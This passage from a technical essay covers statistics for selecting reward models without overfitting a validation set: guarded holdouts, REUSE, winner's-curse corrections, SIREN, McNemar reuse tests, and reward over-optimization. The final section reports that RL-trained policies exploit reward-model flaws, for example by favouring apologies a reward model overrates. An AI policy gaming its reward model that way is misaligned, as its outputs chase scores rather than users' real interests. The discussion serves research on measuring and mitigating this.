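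The Generic Holdout reverses the budget and limits the number of successes. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, designed it for scientists who try many hypotheses and need only a few true ones. Each hypothesis comes with a statistical test whose chance of a false positive is at most $p$. The scientist learns only whether it passed, and stops after $k$ passes or $s$ hypotheses. The chance of accepting even one false hypothesis is then at most

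$$s^k p.$$

For $k = 1$ this is $sp$, the ordinary Bonferroni correction for a list fixed in advance. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the scientist could have written the same list beforehand by assuming each hypothesis would fail. Nobody would do that, because inventing hypotheses takes a lot of work and the search may succeed early.

The limit on passes matters as much as the one-bit answers. One-bit answers alone would not stop the majority-vote attack, which uses only whether each candidate scored above 50%. About half the candidates do, so a limit of three passes would end the attack after about six questions.

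For reward models, a natural hypothesis is that a new candidate is more accurate than the incumbent. The program can check this on the discordant pairs, as McNemar's test does. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed this into a method called REUSE for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round the system proposes $K$ candidates and learns only which one, if any, the program promoted. At round $t$, after $p$ promotions, each comparison gets the error allowance

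$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The last two factors count the possible histories with $p$ promotions and the $K$ candidates in the current round. The others divide the total error rate $\alpha$ among rounds and numbers of promotions. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a classifier of forest types, for 200 rounds. They used holdouts of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, with 30 runs for each size. Under competing methods, up to 20.7% of the promoted changes failed to improve the classifier. Under REUSE, none failed to, and the final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best competitor's.

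This looks more encouraging than Hu and Tang's trials, where stricter acceptance rules did not help. But those trials used as few as 16 selection items, while here the language model also received feedback from 20,000 open development examples. A team can use a guarded holdout to reject bad proposals but still needs enough open data to find good ones.

### What 400 pairs can support

On 400 pairs, a 1-point lead is four pairs, while the standard error of a single score is 2.2 to 2.5 points. Even if the candidates disagree on only those four pairs and the leader wins them all, an equally good candidate would do the same by chance one time in 16. A guard can't be used to establish a 1-point lead at the usual 5% level, because it adds no information to the pairs.

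If 15% of the pairs are discordant, as with the ImageNet classifiers, a single comparison requires a lead of 3.5 points. Under the Generic Holdout, with up to 100 candidates and a 5% total error rate, the required lead is 7 points if the team stops once one candidate passes, 9 points if it stops after two pass, and 10.5 points if it stops after three.

The next table gives the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect, from a large-sample formula by Sun and colleagues:

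$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2q\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

Here $q$ is the discordant share, again 15%, and each round has eight candidates.

| Holdout pairs | Round 1 | Round 20, after 3 promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.3 points | 14.5 points |
| 2,000 | 3.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |

The formula's values are slightly too high at 400 pairs, where an exact calculation gives 6.5 and 13 points. Two merges of the same parents will rarely differ by that much, so the program would reject almost every candidate and the team would learn very little from its holdout.

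Guarantees for reported scores are weaker still. For Thresholdout, the main theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires $T = 3\tau/4$ and $\sigma = \tau/(96\ln(4m/\beta))$ for an error of at most $\tau$ on all $m$ questions, with probability $1-\beta$. Substituting these values into the condition on the size of the holdout gives, for small budgets,

$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

With 100 candidates, a 5% failure rate and a budget of one, the numerator is about 13,800. The team would need 5.5 million pairs to keep the error within 5 points. With 400 pairs, the error is guaranteed only to stay within 587 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers say these values are not intended for direct use.

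The Ladder's constants are better, but not good enough. With 100 submissions and a 5% failure rate, the best step size guarantees an error of at most 45 points with 400 pairs, or 15 points with 10,000. For 100 candidates fixed in advance, the bounds at those sizes are 10.2 and 2.0 points. In practice, all these guards will do better than their guarantees, because the guarantees must hold even against a team deliberately trying to overfit.

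Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, tightened the theory and reached a similar conclusion. Even for a single question, with a threshold of zero and the best choice of noise, their formula for Thresholdout gives a 95% interval of about ±100 points on a holdout of 400. They found that such bounds are often looser than those from splitting the data and using a fresh part for each question. Splitting 400 pairs into four sets of 100 guarantees an error of at most 16 points on four adaptive questions, which is loose but still informative.

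Thresholdout's actual errors were much smaller than the formula allows. In simulations with more than 5,000 examples, it answered 40,000 questions without an error above 10 points, although only about 200 were designed to cause overfitting and the rest were random. To guarantee accuracy like this, Rogers and colleagues propose a method called Guess and Check. Any procedure may supply an estimate and a margin of error from one part of the data, and a program checks them against a separate holdout. The program releases them unchanged if they pass. Otherwise, it releases a rounded holdout score and makes later checks stricter.

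In the paper's simulations, Guess and Check beat data splitting with about 2,000 examples or more. In one test with 30,000 examples, only four of 40,000 guesses failed the check, although the margin grew from 6 to 17 points over the run. A team choosing between merges that differ by a point or two would need much narrower margins.

### When the two sets have different labels

Thresholdout treats any large gap between the open set and the holdout as overfitting. This works only if both sets contain the same kind of pairs with the same kind of labels. Alignment teams may be tempted to use machine labels for the open set and human labels for the holdout, because machine labels are cheap enough for a large set and human labels are affordable only for a small one.

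Suppose the judge mislabels 15% of the open pairs at random, while the labels in the holdout are correct. A reward model with a true accuracy of 75% will score, on average, 67.5% on the open set and 75% on the holdout. The gap of 7.5 points exceeds a threshold of 4 points, even though there is no overfitting. Nearly every good candidate will cause the same false alarm, and each one counts against the budget, so a budget of ten will be gone after about ten candidates. The theorem still holds, because it applies to any open set.

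Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which corrects a candidate's score only if the open set makes it too high. This version can do worse when labels are mismatched. In the earlier example, candidate A has a true accuracy of 74% but agrees with the judge on only 66.8% of pairs. Candidate B, which shares many of the judge's mistakes, has a true accuracy of 70% and agrees with the judge on 75%. The one-sided version would usually report 66.8% for A, because A's open score is too low to trigger a correction, and about 70% for B, so the team would keep B even though it is less accurate.

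The simplest solution is to draw both sets from one pool and label them the same way. Guess and Check is another option because the guess can come from any source. A team could correct its machine-labeled scores with a few human labels, for example with PPI++, and check the corrected scores against a separate human-labeled holdout.

The open pairs should also be new to the reward models, because most models score higher on pairs they trained on, which would again use up the budget. Small sets cause false alarms too. With 400 pairs in each set, the two scores of a 75%-accurate candidate differ by more than 4 points about 19% of the time, before the program adds any noise. With 10,000 pairs in each, as in the synthetic experiment, this practically never happens.

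### When a guarded holdout pays

Suppose a team has 4,000 human-labeled pairs, 15% of them discordant in a typical comparison, and accepts a 5% total risk of a wrong promotion. The lead that a new candidate needs depends on how the team uses the pairs:

| Use of the 4,000 pairs | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| One final decision on all the pairs | about 1 point |
| Ten decisions, each on 400 fresh pairs | 5.5 points |
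| Ten decisions on all the pairs through REUSE (tenth decision, after two promotions) | 3.0 points |

A guard adds nothing for a single decision. For ten decisions, guarded reuse clearly beats splitting the holdout, although each decision takes ten times as much computation. The guarantee no longer applies if someone looks up the exact scores or uses the holdout pairs for training.

A guarded holdout suits an automated merge search because the search makes many decisions and software can control which scores it receives. The search can use detailed scores from a large open set and test only its best candidates on the holdout. A person who runs a few comparisons a month benefits less. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in most Kaggle competitions, which had no such guard, so a team that has a large holdout and reuses it modestly may not need one.

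Teams that share a holdout have more reason to guard it, but they need to do so through the same mechanism. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples that the Ladder needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $M/\varepsilon^3$, where $M$ is the number of separate accounts. Ten teams with a Ladder each would need about ten times as many examples as one team would. A company can avoid this by giving all its teams one common Ladder, since the guarantee holds regardless of who submits the candidates.

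A fresh audit set is simpler when there are only a few hundred pairs or only one reward model to release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this approach for AI agents that update themselves. It freezes each candidate, then collects a new sample to test it. The method needs a correction for the number of candidates and measures tested, but no added noise or count of possible histories. Every decision requires new labels, and the sample is no longer fresh once its results influence the next candidate.

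## Estimating a winner's true quality after selection

A guarded holdout limits how much information a search can extract from a validation set. Selective inference applies after the team has picked the top scorer, and provides an interval for the winner's accuracy that remains valid given how the team chose it. A standard interval ignores this selection. With 100 equally good candidates and independent errors, a standard 95% interval around the top score contains the winner's accuracy only about 8% of the time, because none of the 100 scores can be more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which has probability $0.975^{100}$.

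"Accuracy" in this section means accuracy on new pairs with labels from the same source. The methods below correct for chance in which pairs were sampled, but not for a judge's systematic mistakes.

### Four corrections of the same score

Suppose a team scores 100 candidates on 400 pairs. The average score is 75%, the winner scores 81%, and the runner-up scores 80%. Errors are independent, with a standard error of 2.17 points. This is close to the earlier example with a spread of 1 point, where the winner's true accuracy averaged about 76%.

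| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.0 | 76.8 to 85.2 |
| Simultaneous | 81.0 | 73.5 to 88.5 |
| Conditional | 78.4 | 63.5 to 84.9 |
| Hybrid | 78.4 | 72.3 to 85.0 |
| Shrinkage | 76.1 | 74.3 to 77.8 |

**Simultaneous intervals** are wide enough that all 100 contain their candidates' accuracies at once, with 95% probability. The winner's interval is then valid whichever candidate wins. Each interval is the score plus or minus $c\,e$, where $e$ is the standard error and $c$ solves

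$$\big(2\Phi(c) - 1\big)^K = 0.95.$$

For 100 candidates, $c$ is 3.47, which gives a margin of 7.5 points. The method assumes only that the errors are roughly normal and of known size, and if the errors overlap, the intervals are wider than necessary. It doesn't lower the 81% estimate, so the upper half of the interval is mostly wasted.

**Conditional inference** considers only the validation sets on which this candidate would have won. Its score then has to exceed the runner-up's, so it follows a normal curve with everything below 80% cut off. If the winner's accuracy is $\mu$, its score is $x$ and the runner-up's is $x_0$, the chance of a score of at least $x$ is

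$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((x-\mu)/e\big)}{1-\Phi\big((x_0-\mu)/e\big)}.$$

The estimate is the $\mu$ that makes this chance 50%, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) proves that no other estimate with this property is more precise. The ends of the interval are the values of $\mu$ that make the chance 2.5% and 97.5%. When one candidate is far ahead, the correction disappears and the interval becomes the ordinary one.

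### Why a near-tie ruins the conditional interval

The lower end of the conditional interval depends heavily on how far ahead the winner is:

| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.00 | 80.7 | 74.5 to 85.2 | 74.3 to 85.3 |
| 80.00 | 78.4 | 63.5 to 84.9 | 72.3 to 85.0 |
| 80.75 | 68.2 | 11.8 to 83.5 | 72.2 to 83.6 |

In the last row the winner is ahead by a single pair, and the interval still includes an accuracy of 12%. When a normal curve is cut off far above its mean, nearly all of what remains lies just above the cut-off. We would therefore expect a very poor candidate that won by a fluke to score just above the runner-up. When the lead is small, the lower end of the interval lies roughly $3.7\,e^2/(x-x_0)$ below the winner's score, so halving the lead doubles the distance. Andrews and colleagues point out that the average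 length of such intervals is infinite.

Near-ties are normal in merge searches. With 100 candidates like these, the top two scores are typically 0.9 points apart. Correlated errors help somewhat because they make a given lead count for more. If all the errors have correlation $\rho$, a formula in the paper puts the cut-off at $x-(x-x_0)/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.6$, a 1-point lead counts as much as a 2.5-point lead would with independent errors, and the interval shrinks to 73.5–85.2. But the typical lead also falls from 0.9 to about 0.6 points.

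*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) restates the conditional method as a simple test. The winner passes as better than a fixed standard if its p-value is smaller than the runner-up's p-value times the error rate. Against a standard of 75%, the winner at 81% has a p-value of 0.0028 and the runner-up at 80% has 0.0105. The winner's p-value would have to be below $0.05 \times 0.0105$, or about 0.0005, so it fails. It would also fail an ordinary correction for 100 tests, which sets nearly the same threshold here. The conditional test can beat the ordinary correction only if some of the other candidates are truly worse than the standard.

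The **hybrid method** of Andrews and colleagues limits the damage:

1. Compute a very safe simultaneous interval, for example at 99.5%. Here it runs from 72.2 to 89.8.
2. Assume that the winner's accuracy lies inside it, and redo the conditional calculation under that assumption.
3. Use the remaining 4.5% error allowance for the ends of the new interval.

The hybrid interval can never be longer than the interval in step 1. As the table shows, it's close to the conditional interval when the winner is clearly ahead and much shorter when it isn't. In Andrews and colleagues' simulations with 50 options, the median hybrid interval was shorter than the simultaneous one at every gap they tried. The conditional interval was reliably shorter than the simultaneous one only if the best option was more than four standard errors better than the rest, which would be almost 9 points for our reward models.

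The hybrid method gives a weaker guarantee than conditional intervals, which contain the winner's true quality 95% of the time for each possible winner. Hybrid intervals do so 95% of the time only on average, and can miss almost every time in the rare cases where a bad candidate wins. A team that wants a reliable estimate for whichever candidate wins can probably accept this.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), by Tijana Zrnic and William Fithian, offers another compromise, which concentrates on the winner and its close rivals. The paper also notes that the hybrid needs normal errors whose correlations are known or can be estimated. A team can estimate the correlations if it has saved each candidate's result on each pair. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compared the hybrid with an earlier method by Zrnic and Fithian, and the hybrid's intervals were shorter on average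 in every simulated setting.

### Shrinkage

The fourth correction pulls every score toward the average. If the true accuracies and the errors are normally distributed, it multiplies the winner's lead by the reliability of the scores, here 0.18, so a 6-point lead shrinks to 1.1 points. This is called empirical Bayes because the team estimates the distribution of true accuracies from the scores themselves.

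Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, does the same without assuming that true accuracies are normal:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_k \mid s_k] = s_k + e^2\,\frac{d}{ds_k}\ln f(s_k)$$

Here $b_k$ is the candidate's accuracy, $s_k$ is its score, and $f$ is the density of scores across all candidates. Near the top of the list, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the estimate falls. If $f$ is normal, the formula gives the same 76.1%. But the winner is at the far end of the distribution, where there are too few candidates to estimate the slope well.

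Shrinkage needs no extra step for selection, provided that it uses the right distribution of true accuracies, because it estimates the average true accuracy of candidates that score 81%, as the winner did. It also gives by far the shortest interval in the table, but that interval is calculated as if the spread of true accuracies were known, and the scores of 100 candidates leave it uncertain. An observed standard deviation of 2.4 points is compatible with any true spread from 0 to about 1.6 points, so the winner's estimate could be anywhere from 75.0% to 77.1%.

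Shrinkage makes larger errors when it assumes the wrong distribution of true quality across candidates. If 99 candidates are near-identical merges and one is a much better reward model from a separate training run, shrinkage will remove most of that model's lead as if it were luck. Andrews and colleagues found that the usual version, which assumes a normal distribution, reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it in simulations based on real estimates of economic mobility in US neighborhoods.

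### What happens after an adaptive search

All four corrections assume that the team fixed its list of candidates before looking at any scores. If the team merges its top two candidates and scores the merge on the same pairs, the chance errors that raised their scores also raise the merge's score. Shrinkage treats that score as an ordinary noisy measurement, so it corrects too little. The conditional and hybrid methods condition only on the winner having scored highest. After a merge search, they would also have to account for every earlier score that influenced which candidates were created, and the formulas above don't.

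Simultaneous intervals remain valid under adaptive reuse if they cover every candidate the search could have built, as the earlier union bound does. Covering all 3.3 million possible merges of 16 checkpoints widens the margin from 7.5 points to about 12, which is too wide to be of much use.

### Splitting the pairs

Data splitting is the oldest remedy. The team selects on one part of the pairs and measures the winner on the rest. With an even split of 400 pairs, the interval is 12.0 points wide (±6.0), compared with 12.7 for the hybrid interval and 15.0 for the simultaneous one. Splitting needs no formula for the selection step, and the team can use the first 200 pairs as adaptively as it likes.

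Selecting on only half the pairs leads to a worse choice. In the example with a spread of 1 point, the winner's real lead over the average candidate falls from 1.05 points with 400 selection pairs to 0.78 with 200. That loss seems small in return for an interval that still holds after a merge search. Andrews and colleagues show that the usual split also wastes information, because the first half is still informative about the winner once the calculation allows for selection. They propose better intervals that use both halves, but these require a precise description of how the team selected the winner.

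Because the result of a single random split depends partly on chance, the team can use repeated splitting, which means dividing the pairs many times, selecting and measuring each time, and averaging the results. Different splits may produce different winners, so the average describes how well the selection procedure works with half the pairs, not how good the team's chosen candidate is. The spread between splits is also a poor guide to the uncertainty, because all the splits reuse the same 400 pairs and adding more splits adds no new data.

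### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, build on repeated splitting. Their method, SIREN, is for teams that have searched for good prompts or programs for a language model, but nothing in it depends on what the candidates are. It works like this:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of $K$ candidates.
2. Take a separate evaluation pool that the search never touched, and score the whole shortlist on it.
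3. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Turn each candidate's score on the scoring half, $S_k$, into a weight. Higher scores get larger weights:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

5. Multiply each candidate's held-out score by its weight, and add up the results.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new splits, ten by default, and average.

The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the weights favor the top scorer. When it is near zero, the top scorer gets nearly all the weight.

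To compute the interval, SIREN first calculates how much each item in the pool contributes to the final estimate. An item affects the estimate directly when it is in the held-out half, and indirectly, by shifting the weights, when it is in the scoring half. The multiplier bootstrap then subtracts the average contribution from each item's contribution, multiplies the result by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the products. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the spread of the sums, suitably scaled, estimates the uncertainty. In one test this took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 for a conventional bootstrap that redoes all the splits.

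The weights have to change smoothly for this to work. If the top scorer took all the weight, a tiny change in the scores would usually leave the weights unchanged but occasionally replace the winner, and the bootstrap would capture only the usual case. In simulations with two candidates and 500 items, Zhang and colleagues found that intervals based on a hard choice contained the right value only 89.8% of the time at the worst gap between the candidates, instead of the intended 95%. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

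In another simulation, comparing top scores unfairly favored the system with more candidates. One system had 50 candidates and the other had three, all with a true accuracy of 59.6%. On 500 items, the top score was too high by an average of 4.0 points for the larger system and 1.5 points for the smaller one, and the larger system came out ahead 94% of the time. SIREN's estimate for the larger system was only 0.3 points off, but this was an easy test because any weighted average of equally accurate candidates' scores would have done well.

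### What the default temperature measures

The simulations used a temperature of 0.1, but the default in the experiments on real models was 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 the weights are almost equal. In a shortlist with one candidate at 81% and nine at 75%, the best candidate gets $e^{0.81}/(e^{0.81}+9e^{0.75})$, or 10.6% of the weight, compared with 10% under equal weights.

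| Temperature | Weight of the best candidate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.0% | 75.60 |
| 1 | 10.6% | 75.63 |
| 0.1 | 16.8% | 76.0 |
| 0.01 | 97.8% | 80.9 |

With the default setting, SIREN's estimate is within a few hundredths of a point of the shortlist's average accuracy. This is correct for a team that deploys a candidate almost at random from the shortlist, but a team that deploys the top scorer needs an estimate of that candidate's true accuracy.

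In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, with two search methods and four budgets, which makes 176 cases. Shortlists had six or ten prompts, and the evaluation pools had 1,101 or 1,251 questions. They compared SIREN's estimate and the highest score in the shortlist with a reference value. On average, the highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. SIREN's estimate matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with only 109 for the highest score.

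But the reference is SIREN's own weighted average, calculated on the same scores with 100,000 splits instead of ten, so close agreement is nearly guaranteed. When the researchers judged each method against its own target, the average errors were 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. Even these errors look too small for a test on new questions, since one score on a pool of this size has a standard error of about 1.3 points. In a more demanding check on a separate set of law questions, SIREN's estimate was 0.66 points above the target set by its own weighting rule.

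With the smallest budget and random search, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5% in mathematics with its default prompt. SIREN estimated the tuned score at 21.3%, which suggests that tuning did great harm, but repeated splitting with a hard choice estimated it at 32.3%. The shortlist evidently contained some very bad prompts, and a team that picked the best one would have scored almost as well as with the default.

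A lower temperature brings the target closer to the top scorer but restores the instability that the smooth weights are meant to prevent. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 1 percentage point multiplies a candidate's weight by 2.7, and with a few hundred pairs, many such leads are due to chance. To learn one chosen reward model's accuracy, a team would do better to measure it on the separate pool.

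SIREN's guarantee holds for any amount of adaptive reuse during the search, because the pool is separate. It no longer holds if results on the pool influence another search. It also requires independent items and a pool that is large compared with the shortlist.

### When the winner's luck makes a test safer

A team that chose its incumbent for its top validation score often needs to know only whether an updated version is better, not how accurate the incumbent is. The standard advice is to discard the old validation set and compare the two on fresh pairs. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, show that the old set is sometimes safe to reuse.

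The reason is that an update has to beat the incumbent's inflated score, which is the lock-in that Hu and Tang found in their loops. This requirement protects against false improvements here, although it could block real ones in their loops.

Reusing old pairs also saves evaluations. The incumbent has already been evaluated on them, so each old pair needs one new evaluation, while each fresh pair needs two. With an old set of 256 pairs, 256 new evaluations yield 256 comparisons by reuse or 128 on fresh pairs. With 334 evaluations, the team can reuse all 256 old pairs and add 39 fresh ones, for 295 comparisons instead of the 167 it would get from fresh pairs alone. For reward models, saving labels may matter more than saving computation, since reusing the old set requires no new labels.

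The decision rule is the exact McNemar test. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that the update repairs (the incumbent was wrong and the update is right) and $c$ the number on which it regresses. All other pairs drop out. If the update is no better than the incumbent, each discordant pair is a repair with probability at most one half, so the team calculates how often a fair coin would do as well:

$$p = 2^{-(b+c)} \sum_{r=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{r}$$

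It adopts the update if $p$ is at most 5%. With 256 pairs, of which 40 are discordant, the update needs at least 26 repairs against 14 regressions, a lead of 4.7 points. With 128 pairs, of which 20 are discordant, it needs at least 15 repairs against 5 regressions, a lead of 7.8 points.

An average bias against the update would not guarantee the 5% limit, because the test depends on rare outcomes. Chen and Li's proof therefore works pair by pair. The incumbent was wrong on every repaired pair and right on every regressed pair, so replacing a regression with a repair takes a correct answer away from the incumbent, which can only reduce its chance of having won the selection. It follows that, given that the incumbent won, repairs are less likely and the update can't be more likely to pass. The argument holds however much the candidates' mistakes overlap, so the overlap doesn't need to be estimated.

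### How well the reuse test worked

Chen and Li tried the test on updates to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each update, they picked the best of three models on 256 items, trained it further, and decided whether to keep the result. Half of the updates used a balanced recipe that usually helps, and the rest used recipes meant to make the model worse, such as training repeatedly on a small set. The fresh comparison in the table is a slightly less strict version of the test, with more power than the standard one.

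| | Bank customers' messages | Word inflection |
|---|---|---|
| New evaluations allowed | 256 | 334 |
| Balanced updates accepted, reuse | 22 of 24 | 26 of 32 |
| Balanced updates accepted, fresh pairs | 21 of 24 | 28 of 32 |
| Damaging recipes accepted, reuse | 0 of 24 | 1 of 32 |
| Damaging recipes accepted, fresh pairs | 0 of 24 | 0 of 32 |
| Final accuracy, reuse | 79.0% | 62.0% |
| Final accuracy, fresh pairs | 78.8% | 62.3% |

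Only one update from a damaging recipe was accepted, and it improved accuracy by 1.9 points on test items. Both methods clearly beat accepting every update, which ended at 62.2% and 60.1%. But the final models were not significantly more accurate with the extra pairs than with fresh pairs. The balanced updates gained 10 to 12 points on average, and 128 fresh pairs are usually enough to detect a gain of that size.

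Reuse helped more with an older collection of 112 updates, all of which had improved test accuracy. Reuse led to 99 accepted updates, compared with 86 for fresh testing, and average accuracy was 1.0 points higher with reuse. This comparison was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence.

Reuse also made it easier to stop early. If the incumbent was right on most of the remaining items, the update can correct few more errors, so the test can reject it early without changing any decision. On the bank messages, this would have saved an average of 96 of the 256 evaluations, compared with 48 for fresh pairs.

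Reusing the pairs that selected the incumbent tends to understate an update's gain, because luck inflated the incumbent's score on those pairs. This drag averaged 1.1 to 1.8 points. An approximate formula in the paper implies that 256 reused pairs are better than 128 fresh ones if the drag is below 29% of the update's true gain. For the measured drag, that gain would have to be at least 4 to 6 points. The drag should be smaller for a merge that contains the incumbent, but merges of similar models rarely gain 4 points.

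### Why most merge searches don't qualify

The guarantee requires the team to fix an update plan for every candidate that might win, including the data and random seeds, before it sees the validation set. The team needs to carry out only the winner's plan. It must also select the incumbent by accuracy, on the same kind of independent pairs, with the same kind of labels, as the test uses.

A plan such as "merge the winner with this particular model at weight 0.5" keeps the test's 5% limit on false passes. Choosing the merge weight by its score on the same pairs breaks that guarantee, because the choice favors weights that scored well by luck. Chen and Li give a small example with 19 items and two updates that are exactly as good as the incumbent. Each would pass the test by luck 2.8% of the time. If the team picks whichever scored higher on those items and then tests it on them, the rate is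 5.3%, just over the limit. With 21 merge weights, if the tests were independent and each had a 4% chance of a false pass, at least one would pass 58% of the time. Merges at neighboring weights overlap heavily, so the real rate would be lower, but it could still exceed 5%.

Even merging the top two scorers at a fixed weight breaks the rule, because the scores determine the second parent. The team can still tune the merge on other pairs and use the old set for the final comparison. It can do this only once, because the theorem covers a single update and doesn't limit the errors that build up over several. After a promotion, the new incumbent depends on the old set in a different way, so the next update needs fresh pairs.

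## From a wrongly chosen reward model to the trained policy

A team can use a fresh audit set to estimate how accurate its chosen reward model is, but its goal is a good chatbot. If the team picks a slightly worse reward model, training makes the chatbot (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) write more of whatever that model overrates. A slightly worse photo classifier also makes slightly more mistakes, but those mistakes don't change the photos it sorts.

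*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose such responses make up 1% of a policy's output, are always worse than the alternative, and always get the top score. About 2% of validation pairs will contain one. In a reward model that is otherwise 75% accurate, the flaw lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points, less than the standard error of a score on 400 pairs. But with best-of-16 sampling, 15% of prompts will have at least one response containing an apology, and the system will return it. With 256 samples, the share is 92%. PPO can make the problem worse, because each update makes apologies more common.

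The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem as a shift in distribution. The validation pairs come from one distribution of responses and the optimized policy produces another, so high accuracy on the validation pairs guarantees little about accuracy on the policy's responses. Machine-generated labels can make this worse. If the judge that produces them also favors apologies, a reward model with the same bias gets a higher selection score.

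### Over-optimization is not overfitting

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, distinguishes two failures that look alike, overfitting and over-optimization. An overfitted model does well on the data it was fitted to but badly on new data for the same task. In over-optimization, the policy gets better at earning high scores from the reward model, but those scores stop tracking what users want. Testing on new pairs of the same kind would show that an accuracy of 81% was inflated and would confirm a real accuracy of 76%, but a policy trained against that reward model could still get worse.

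The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of them to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against these smaller models and scored the results with the gold one. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from where it started, these curves fitted well:

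$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The KL divergence for best-of-$N$ is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data, so the ranking of two candidates at $N = 16$ may not hold at $N = 1{,}000$.

Part of the shortfall is the winner's curse again, this time among responses. If a response's score is its quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the real share of any gain in score is the reliability of the scores. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, computed numerically how this share depends on accuracy $a$, but the relation also has a closed form:

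$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

At 75% accuracy, exactly half of the gain is real. The improvement from best-of-$N$ is proportional to the square root of the share of the gain that is real. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and 400 pairs, the team chose a reward model with about 76% accuracy when the best had 77.5%. Under this formula, the wrong choice would reduce the improvement by about 4%, which most teams could accept.

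If reward models erred only in this way, accuracy would be all a team needed to know about them, and, as Gao and colleagues point out, more optimization could never lower the gold score. In their experiments it did, so real errors must often be more like the apologies, concentrated in particular kinds of response that an optimizer can find.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models that were built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and differed in how many of their training labels were randomly flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers measured accuracy on the RewardBench pairs, optimized a policy against the imperfect reward model, and compared that policy's gain in gold score with the gain from optimizing against the gold model.

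Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance for best-of-$N$ and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The policy from the most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-$N$ and 0.52 for PPO. This measure is 1 if that policy always ranks first, and picking one of the nine reward models at random would give 0.31. So choosing by accuracy was better than choosing at random, but it often missed the best reward model.

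These correlations would probably be weaker in a merge search. Randomly flipping labels produces reward models that range from good to poor, whereas merges of the same parents are similar in quality, and correlations weaken when candidates differ little. Training on randomly flipped labels also gives a reward model fewer systematic errors than training on a biased judge's labels would.

*RewardBench 2* allows a larger comparison with real reward models. Malik and colleagues used 113 of them to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks:

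| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark identifies the very poor reward models. Among the nine that suited the policy, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had no visible effect on the PPO result (the correlation, recalculated from the published scores, is −0.26, which is weak evidence with only nine models). The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at best-of-16, yet PPO with it hardly improved the policy. It had started from Llama Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Without the three very poor reward models, the correlation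 between benchmark score and PPO result across the other 14 is −0.72.

Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model. Each of their PPO figures is the score of the best checkpoint across several settings, so these figures are selected maxima too, though it's hard to see how that could produce a 5-point gap.

Other results from 2024 to 2026 point the same way:

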